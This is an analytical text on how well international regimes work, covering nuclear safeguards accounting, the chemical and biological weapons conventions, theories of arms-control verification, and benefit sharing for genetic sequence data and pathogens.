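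The case for design is still incomplete. Breitmeier and colleagues treat the depth of the rules as an intermediate step that depends partly on the problem and the politics, and the data are consistent with that assumption. States may write demanding rules when they have already decided to act, and then comply for the same reason. Deep rules can also fit a problem badly. MARPOL's discharge limits were strict, but they applied at a point where crews could easily break them. The comparison has no measure of whether a rule acts on the activity that causes the harm, so neither database has directly tested whether this kind of fit matters.

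Expert scoring is a further weakness. For regimes in both databases, when the two sets of coders disagreed about who held power, the Regimes Database coders gave the states that wanted action the stronger position about 70 per cent of the time. Coders also usually know how a regime turned out. If they know it failed, they may rate its problem as harder or its rules as weaker, which would exaggerate the link between each rating and the outcome.

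Changes within a single regime are useful because many features of the problem stay the same. Breitmeier and colleagues tested whether their main factors, together with the strongest feature of the regime, could predict changes from one period to the next. Depending on the measure, they predicted between 55 and 82 per cent of the improvements but none of the declines. New technology can make once-effective rules fail, as stern trawlers did in the North Atlantic, and the model cannot detect this.

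### The disputed effect of the sulphur protocol

Some researchers have avoided expert scores by estimating a treaty's effect from emissions data. They have to work out what would have happened without the treaty, and the answer depends heavily on that estimate. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal discuss a common way to score a regime:

effectiveness = (actual performance − performance without the regime) ÷ (best joint outcome − performance without the regime)

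Suppose a group of countries emits 60 units of a pollutant under a treaty, the best joint outcome is 30, and we estimate that they would have emitted 90 without the treaty. They have cut 30 units out of a possible 60, so the score is 0.5. If we instead estimate that they would have emitted 70 without the treaty, they have cut 10 out of a possible 40, and the score falls to 0.25, even though the treaty and the actual emissions are the same.

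The 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur illustrates the difficulty. Early studies found that its parties had cut emissions more than they would have without it. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that states join such agreements voluntarily, so those that already intend to cut are more likely to sign. After allowing for this, they found that the countries that ratified had cut their emissions significantly but that the protocol had no discernible effect.

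A later study, summarised by LSE, reached a different result. It used global emissions data to estimate how emissions of each pollutant would have changed if states had not ratified. It found sizeable cuts from the Helsinki Protocol, the 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides and a 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, which include fumes from fuels and solvents. This method removes some of the bias because it does more than compare states that joined with those that stayed out. But a government that had just decided to close its coal plants might sign in the same year, and its past emissions would not reflect that decision.

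Even if the later study is right, it provides little evidence about fit. The Helsinki Protocol set a percentage cut for each country and let governments choose how to reach it, so its effect is evidence about whether an international target changes national policy, not about whether a limit on chimneys works better than some other rule. Cuts in nitrogen oxides and volatile compounds, which come from many small sources as well as large ones, also suggest that a treaty can work without an easy control point.

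### Judging fit before the results are in

The evidence so far supports the claim that poorly understood and contentious problems are harder to govern, and the content of the rules seems to make a difference beyond that. The stronger claim, that regimes succeed because their instruments reach the right activities, rests mostly on individual cases and on the tanker comparison. It also easily becomes circular, because one can always explain a success by pointing to an activity the rule reached and a failure by pointing to one it missed.

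To avoid this, someone has to assess a rule before its results are known. The proposed cap on plastic production can be assessed this way because governments have not adopted one. The assessor would have to name one harm, such as litter at sea, and estimate how much of it each activity causes. They would then count the firms at the control point, which here means the polymer plants, and estimate what share of the harm depends on what happens there. That share is hard to estimate for litter because it depends on which products the plastic goes into.

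The assessment also needs to list the likely ways to escape the rule, such as production in countries that refuse to join, and to state in advance how much escape the rule can tolerate. Assessors who set this limit after seeing the results could make almost any result look acceptable.

A problem's difficulty must be measured separately from the instrument used to address it. The measure would cover how many people cause the harm, the cost of alternatives, the conflicts of interest and the state of knowledge. It must leave out the number of actors at the control point, because that number depends on the rule states choose.

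If difficulty explains success, two equally strict rules for the same problem should do about equally well, as long as the same states back them. If fit matters, the rule that addresses more of the harm by regulating actors who find it hard to cheat should do better. For litter, one could compare a cap on all plastic with a ban on particular throwaway products. The forecaster has to specify in advance what will count as success, by what date, and how much litter there would be with neither rule. The predictions could be tested if two countries or regions adopted different rules, though their reasons for choosing differently might also affect the results.

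Past regimes can also supply some evidence, if raters use only the treaty text and facts available when states adopted it. Obscure treaties would be better material, because hiding the outcome of a famous one such as the Montreal Protocol is nearly impossible. Raters would also have to keep their original ratings when later facts prove them wrong. Someone who had rated the Protocol's feedstock exemption as harmless, as its experts did, should record a failed forecast, because researchers later measured leaks. Lowering the rating afterward would make the theory look right whatever happened.

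## Accounting for nuclear material and inspecting chemical and biological plants

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither exists in nature in usable form. A state has to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, or raise the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from the 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent. Either method takes a large and expensive plant. It is therefore clear from the physics alone that controls on these materials apply to something every bomb-maker needs. However, civilian nuclear power uses the same materials and kinds of plant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, but they must accept safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of the material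 goes into weapons.

### Keeping accounts of plutonium and uranium

The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, including manufacturing losses. It also sets a timeliness goal for each material, based on how long a state would take to turn it into bomb parts. Separated plutonium could be ready within weeks, while low-enriched uranium would need months of further enrichment.

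| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The operator of a plant measures everything that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is inside. Inspectors audit these records and take their own samples. They then work out the material balance:

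material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and ends with 330. That leaves 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 330 = 20 kilograms unaccounted for, or two and a half significant quantities. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

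Inspectors can usually account for the fuel at a power reactor by counting it, because it comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid, so the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid and has to be measured. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent, about what the IAEA expects at such a plant, is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

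Inspectors have to allow for this error when they set the alarm threshold. If they accept one false alarm in every twenty years when nothing is taken, the threshold must be about 132 kilograms, or 1.65 times the error. Removing 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were taken. The chance of an alarm would reach 95 per cent only if about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, were missing.

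Closing the accounts every month reduces the error to 6.7 kilograms, because a month's output is about 670 kilograms. The loss that inspectors would catch 95 per cent of the time falls to about 22 kilograms. But a thief could take one kilogram a month and have enough for a bomb in eight months. If an instrument always reads 1 per cent too high, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling out, and reach 80 kilograms again after a year. The agency therefore adds cameras, seals, sensors in the tanks and inspectors who stay at the plant, to make it harder to carry plutonium out unseen. The bookkeeping is weakest at the plants that produce the most dangerous material, but there are very few of them. Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has built a reprocessing plant of this size.

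### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Accurate accounts of declared material do not reveal nuclear work that a state hides. Iraq had joined the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year and accounted for all the fuel for its research reactors. Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at plants elsewhere, but in practice the inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take the reactor fuel and extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb before the agency noticed. The war of 1991 stopped the work.

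US intelligence had done little better than inspectors. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the Gulf War and kept parts of it hidden for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which extends states' reporting from nuclear material to related activities, including uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium. The host may cover equipment to protect its secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their questions. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140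 states have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

### Iran without inspectors

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. By their last accounts, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had spared, as the IAEA (2025) told its board, but a second war began in February 2026.

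In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power station in the previous three months. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, but by then the agency had gone about seventeen months without this check.

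The agency's inspectors have also never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the uranium stock remains near the plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but nobody has been able to check.

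Air-monitoring stations picked up the illegal CFC-11 from far away, but stored uranium gives off almost nothing that a distant instrument could detect. If inspectors return, they will know from the old accounts how much material to look for, but until then the accounts cannot show whether anyone has moved or used it.

Iran's main stated reason for refusing access is the threat of attack. In November, according to The Business Times, it argued that it need not submit to full monitoring while the United States threatens to strike it. Russia and China support Iran, and all three governments want the fighting to end and guarantees against further attacks before inspections fully resume. Iran also objects that inspections could help its enemies, and it has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Attacks followed IAEA findings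 twice in eighteen months, though this does not show that inspectors helped to plan them. Iran also said that a US offer of $20 million for information on its nuclear work could lead inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

### Chemical weapons: a ban defined by purpose, with lists and inspections

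Thousands of chemicals are poisonous and industry uses many of them every day, so chemical weapons cannot be controlled by weighing one or two materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, therefore defines the ban by purpose. It counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under this rule, which lawyers and diplomats call the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal for purifying water but is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb.

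Inspectors cannot observe a purpose directly, so the convention adds three lists, or schedules, of chemicals to watch.

- Schedule 1 contains warfare agents with hardly any civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ink and textile dyes but is one step away from mustard gas. For most of these chemicals a plant must report when it handles more than a tonne a year and becomes open to inspection above ten.
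- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of some plastics. The reporting threshold is 30 tonnes and the inspection threshold 200.

Many other organic chemical plants must also report, because they could switch to making weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a staff of roughly 500, compare a plant's records with its tanks and equipment. This is feasible because the quantities are large. A plant that buys fifty tonnes of thiodiglycol to make ink should be able to show a matching amount of ink. An army needs chemical agents by the tonne, so small discrepancies matter much less than they do with plutonium.

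The general purpose criterion bans chemicals by purpose, so it covers those the lists leave out, including new ones. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018 belonged to the Novichok family, which the schedules did not then include. Using it was already illegal, and the parties added the family to Schedule 1 the next year. Until then, nobody had to declare the chemicals and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them, because routine checks depend on lists that someone must update.

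Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects cheating at an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. No state has ever asked for one. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors never accepted its declaration as complete, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine.

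By 2023 the states that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed all of their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some of this success came from the problem being easier, since armies had found the weapons awkward to use against troops with masks and protective suits, and the United States had already decided in the 1980s to destroy much of its old stock. The inspections are better evidence that the regime fits its problem, because a government that had lost interest in its own weapons could still want to know whether its neighbours had kept theirs.

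### Biological weapons: a similar ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, also defines its ban by purpose. It forbids microbes and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no schedules, routine inspections or verification body. A support unit of about four people in Geneva organises meetings and collects the yearly reports that states have promised to submit, though many fail to do so. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

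The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed.

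Biological weapons would remain harder to verify than nuclear or chemical ones even with more inspectors. A material balance works for plutonium because plutonium does not multiply, but a laboratory can declare every vial of a microbe, divert a few drops and regrow a large stock within days. Inspectors can therefore infer little about intentions from quantities. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a crew can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Defensive research may require small amounts of the agents that an attacker would use.

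Negotiators nevertheless worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States argued that the measures would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Supporters answered that visits would at least make it harder to hide a weapons programme behind a civilian site.

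In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed to create two bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to support cooperation between countries. Neither would have had inspectors. The August 2025 session also ended without an agreed package. The next month, Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention. The working group's mandate ends no later than the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027.

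### Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure others

In 2001 the United States objected that inspections would reveal too little to catch cheats and would expose too much about everyone else. Coe and Vaynman built a theory of arms control on the conflict between these two concerns. They note that secrecy alone cannot explain why states fail to agree, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go anywhere. A state refuses such access when what the inspectors see would also help an enemy.

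In their model one state might arm and another watches it. Leaving out the model's discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which a cheat loses once the watching state finds out. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. Suppose S is 3, G is 12, k is 0.2 and λ is 10 per cent. To deter cheating, the watching state needs to detect an unfinished effort about 26 per cent of the time. If the watched state becomes skilled enough to double its chance of success to 20 per cent, and everything else stays the same, the required detection rate rises to about 67 per cent.

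Satellites and spies may reveal enough to deter cheating. If they do not, the state being watched has to open itself to inspection, which is safe only up to a point. Past that point, the watching state learns enough to gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is still safe for the inspected state. Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because states could always add more inspections.

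Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in talks between the world wars. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval powers limited large warships without inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In 1987 the two sides agreed to narrower inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor for one missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Better technology and narrower access reduced the security risk enough for both sides to accept.

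Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case and also the most open to dispute. Iraq had largely given up its banned weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam's palaces and the security office that hid the weapons programmes and also guarded his life. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The recordings support their account of why Iraq resisted, but they are weaker evidence that the United States would have settled for disarmament, since it also wanted Saddam removed.

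One suggested remedy is an independent inspectorate, which can tell the world whether a state is complying and keep everything else confidential. This works only if the inspected state trusts the inspectorate, and Iran has suggested that an American reward could turn IAEA inspectors into spies.

### Which technologies make inspections acceptable

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how a technology itself affects the chances of arms control. Because almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, they rate each technology on two scales rather than simply sorting technologies into dual use and military.

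Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the object looks like, whether civilian and military versions develop along different paths, where states deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, a state needs more information to detect a violation, which Vaynman and Volpe call the detection problem.

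Integration is how widely states use a technology across their armed forces and economy, and how cheaply they can spread it further. An inspector who looks at a widely used technology may learn about many other weapons or products, which creates a disclosure problem. Vaynman and Volpe expect the two scales to produce the following combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft, artillery) |
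| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear and chemical technology) | Both problems at once, a "dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970) |

To test this, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure it included everything states had limited. Some technologies, such as drones, changed category as they became cheap and common, so the list produced 29 episodes. They rated the technology in each episode on both scales and compared the ratings with the agreements states reached and with what negotiators said about their difficulties.

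Vaynman and Volpe use the nuclear case to explain why states accepted such intrusive safeguards. An American official pointed out in 1967 that intelligence could often find a nuclear plant, but that learning what went on inside usually required an inspection. Yet a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they saw no wider military danger and hoped that inspections would reassure Moscow. Vaynman and Volpe concede that inspection data could help an enemy target the nuclear plants themselves. West Germany could tolerate that risk, but it is more serious for Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel have bombed in two wars. The danger of disclosure therefore also depends on who sees the information and whether the inspected state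 expects an attack.

Space technology is the clearest test because it changed while the rivals stayed the same. Early satellites did a few recognisable jobs, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites were serving both armies and businesses. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978. The Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it harmless. The talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ruined relations, and the same two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, so hostility alone does not explain the failure. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban could not be verified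 and that inspections would risk disclosing sensitive information.

The missile treaties are harder to interpret. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar limit succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the difference, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. Soviet space rockets and missiles had shared boosters and launch sites, but by around 1970 the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and distinct. Vaynman and Volpe have some good evidence. In 1962 American analysts had found the main Soviet space facilities but could not tell them apart from the missile programme, whereas by 1971 they could do so easily. But satellites also improved over those years, so both changes may have been necessary.

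They rate support for the theory as strong in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five. Three of the neutral cases are limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, where the role of technology is hard to separate from that of power. The other two are early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, where states had other reasons not to want limits.

Vaynman and Volpe class biotechnology as hard to recognise and widely used in the civilian economy, so they expect no agreement. States nevertheless signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as partial support for their theory because states could not agree on how to verify it. Chemical technology does not fit the theory neatly either, because few soldiers handle chemical weapons but industry uses chemicals widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections, as the theory predicts for weapons with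 few military uses, and chemical companies pressed for limits on those inspections to protect trade secrets.

This record is less conclusive than the count suggests. The hypothesis predicts only "modest" prospects for the two mixed combinations, so either success or failure would fit. The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear treaty of 1968 both count as strong support for it. Anyone who rates these technologies also knows how the talks turned out, which was a weakness of the regime databases too. The best evidence comes from archival records in which officials gave detection and disclosure as their reasons before the talks had ended.

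Vaynman and Volpe say that technology does not determine the outcome and that its effect may depend on the balance of power or the number of states involved. Where both problems are severe, as they expect with military AI, they suggest limiting behaviour, whose effects others can observe, instead of possession. But nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 worked this way. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them.

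Vaynman and Volpe's list also leaves out anything that is only a component or a means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They quickly rate both as very widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military uses, which would put them in the dead zone. But they argue that states have never seriously tried to limit such things by treaty, because the benefits of mutual restraint were low, and that including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. The 29 episodes therefore provide no direct evidence about whether states could agree to limit chips or computers if they wanted to.

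## When a treaty on physical things meets data and software

Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium because any that leaves one tank must be somewhere else. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the same accounting can't detect copies. States have faced this problem with rules on access to plants, animals and microbes, whose genetic sequences researchers can now download, and with export controls on military technology, some of which is now software.

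### Permission to take a sample

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, those who profit from genetic resources (plants, animals and microbes whose genes may be useful) should share the benefits with the countries and communities that conserve them. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, sets out a procedure for this. A firm that wants to collect soil bacteria abroad, for example, must first get that country's permission and agree terms, such as a royalty on any antibiotic it develops. The firm's own government is supposed to check that it did so. The protocol has 142 parties, but the United States has joined neither treaty.

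The control point is access to the organism. A country can bargain over access because the firm needs an organism that lives on its territory, and the country loses that bargaining power once the firm can do without the organism.

A laboratory reads the order of the chemical letters in a bacterium's DNA and uploads it to a public database. A chemist in another country can then download the sequence, order a synthetic copy of one gene and put it into yeast without handling the bacterium. El Espectador's *COP17* points out that governments had written their access rules for physical material. Diplomats call such data digital sequence information. They have not agreed whether the term covers only DNA and RNA or also proteins and other substances that cells make, according to Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*.

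A source country may lose its claim unless the original agreement covered sequence data or the database shows where the sample came from. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that only 16 per cent of sequences in the three main public databases show a country of origin. These databases are open to anyone, and users download from them 34 million times a year. Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because a drug company may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to find one useful feature, and nobody could work out how much each country had contributed to the drug.

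### Charging companies: the Cali Fund

The parties to the biodiversity convention began discussing sequence data in 2016. In Cali, Colombia, in 2024, they created a fund instead of matching sequences to users. Whole industries should contribute to it, including drug and cosmetics makers and plant and animal breeders. The fund opened in February 2025, and at least half of its money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

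Under Convention on Biological Diversity decision 16/2, a company in these industries should contribute if, averaged over three years, it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. A firm with assets of $30 million, sales of $40 million and profit of $6 million exceeds the asset and profit thresholds, so it should contribute $60,000 on the profit basis or $40,000 on the revenue basis. The two amounts are equal when profit is a tenth of revenue, so a firm with a higher margin pays less if it chooses revenue. The amount depends on the size of the company, not on how much sequence data it uses.

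By 10 November 2026 the fund had received 10,588 dollars from five small companies, about a thousandth of one per cent of the billion dollars or so its designers had hoped for each year. The target was reasonable. A London School of Economics study, which Asianet Newsable summarises, identified 21,690 companies in 100 countries that might contribute, and put the total at about 3.65 billion dollars a year. Another estimate, which allowed for companies that would not pay or that use little sequence data, was 929 million. No major drug company has paid, though UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* (2026) cites a calculation that the 15 largest alone could have paid 756 million dollars on their 2025 results. That is less than half of 1 per cent of their combined profits, presumably because most of them would pay less on the revenue basis.

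Payment to the fund is voluntary, and no country has passed a law to encourage it. Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, said a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Companies also object to the rules. Brazil, India and South Africa have their own laws on paying for genetic resources, and a firm that pays the fund cannot be sure that those countries will accept the payment as meeting their requirements. The drug industry's international federation correctly adds that not every medicine depends on sequence data, but any charge that avoids tracing sequences will include some firms that hardly use them.

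When the parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026, they reaffirmed the rates, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports, and postponed the unsettled rules to their next meeting in 2028. The parties moved the control point from millions of downloads to some 22,000 companies, which already keep audited accounts, but did not require any of them to pay. The nearly empty fund is therefore poor evidence against charging users.

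### Sharing pathogens under the Pandemic Agreement

A similar dispute is holding up the Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025. They left the system for sharing pathogens to an annex, and states cannot sign the agreement until they settle the annex.

Article 12 of the agreement puts sharing samples and sequences "on an equal footing" with sharing benefits ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

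In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would make about 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produced them. At least half of that share would be donated, and the rest would be available at affordable prices. The text in "The World and Japan" Database also commits the negotiators to address both traceability and open access to data, but they have not yet found a way to combine the two.

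Both sides cite the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists put the virus's genome online in early January 2020, which helped others develop a vaccine quickly, according to the head of the drug industry's federation, quoted in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Rich countries then got vaccines almost at once, while poorer ones waited.

Many poorer countries therefore want users to accept binding terms before they see any data. In December 2025, more than 80 states proposed standard contracts for this (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Wealthy countries have accepted the 20 per cent share but oppose making it a condition of access to data because, they argue, conditions would slow research when speed matters most. For example, a scientist studying how a virus enters human cells has to analyse its genes together with data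 on human proteins, which is harder if some of the data sit in a closed database. Hindustan Times reports that developed countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously (*No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*), which would make it impossible to tell which companies owed anything.

The WHO already runs an exchange of this kind for pandemic influenza, in which countries submit virus samples in return for fairer access to vaccines. But it was designed around samples, and makers of conventional flu vaccines need a physical virus that they can grow.

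Negotiators compared two designs in July 2026. Under the Africa Group's proposal, national and regional institutions would keep the samples and raw data and control access to them. The European Union would leave existing laboratories and databases in place and bring them under common rules. Both proposals would give each sample a permanent identifier and attach it to every sequence made from that sample, so that officials could trace the sequence's origin. Buder notes that the identifier would not itself create a legal duty. A user could also easily copy the sequence into another file without the identifier.

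In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that governments should instead impose the duty to share when they authorise and buy manufacturers' products, and leave the data open. Love, who directs a campaign group on access to medicines, reasons that governments have more reliable power over manufacturers at that stage. Several countries may hold the same pathogen, so no single country gains much by withholding it, and tracking who used which sequence may be impractical.

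Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a group that supports the poorer countries' position, told KBIA that a company that has signed nothing at the start can refuse years later. Her objection is strong if the WHO has to ask for a contract afterwards, but weaker if a regulator can refuse to approve the product. However, a government in a pandemic is unlikely to hold back a vaccine its own people need. Manufacturers' most important markets are also mostly in rich countries, which would have to enforce the duty largely for the benefit of others.

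The United States has left the WHO and is signing separate agreements that trade health aid for pathogen data. These agreements could give it another route to the data and weaken any closed system.

In September 2026 WHO members were close to agreeing what a country should do when it finds a dangerous pathogen (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). It would assess the risk, notify the WHO, release samples and sequences through designated institutions and attach identifiers. Members had not agreed whether any of these steps would be compulsory. The next round ended on 13 November without a final text, although its Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on both access and benefits (Boursorama, 2026, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*). Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027, and members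 still aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls have covered information for much longer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. They keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies, and they change the lists by consensus. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license an export.

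The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers. Each can include equipment, materials, software and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The design of a controlled laser may therefore need a licence, as the laser does, and emailing the design abroad generally counts as an export.

The members' lists do not cover basic scientific research or public-domain technology and software, which people can pass on without restriction. These exclusions keep licensing officers from deciding what scientists may publish. Excluding public-domain material is also practical, because a licence cannot bring back something that anyone can download.

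In 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They wanted to control products like FinFisher, spyware sold to governments. The entry covered the systems that create, deliver and control such programs, and the technology for developing them, but not the programs themselves. In an early effect reported by Just Security, VUPEN, a French company that sold ways of exploiting unpublished software flaws, said it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

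Security researchers objected that the wording also described their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a short program that exploits it and sends it to the software's maker. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the entry. Security companies including Symantec and FireEye replied that the definition also covered protective software that modifies other programs, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The control on technology would also have covered the researchers' test programs.

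SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that researchers often send flaws to a shared address without knowing who will read the message, and if the reader is a foreign national, the report could count as an export. A company might also be unable to warn its foreign offices of a threat in time. After receiving many such comments, the department withdrew the proposal.

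Because the controls excluded information in the public domain, a researcher who posted an exploit online for everyone, including criminals, would have needed no licence. But a researcher who sent it privately to the software's maker, so the flaw could be fixed first, might have needed one.

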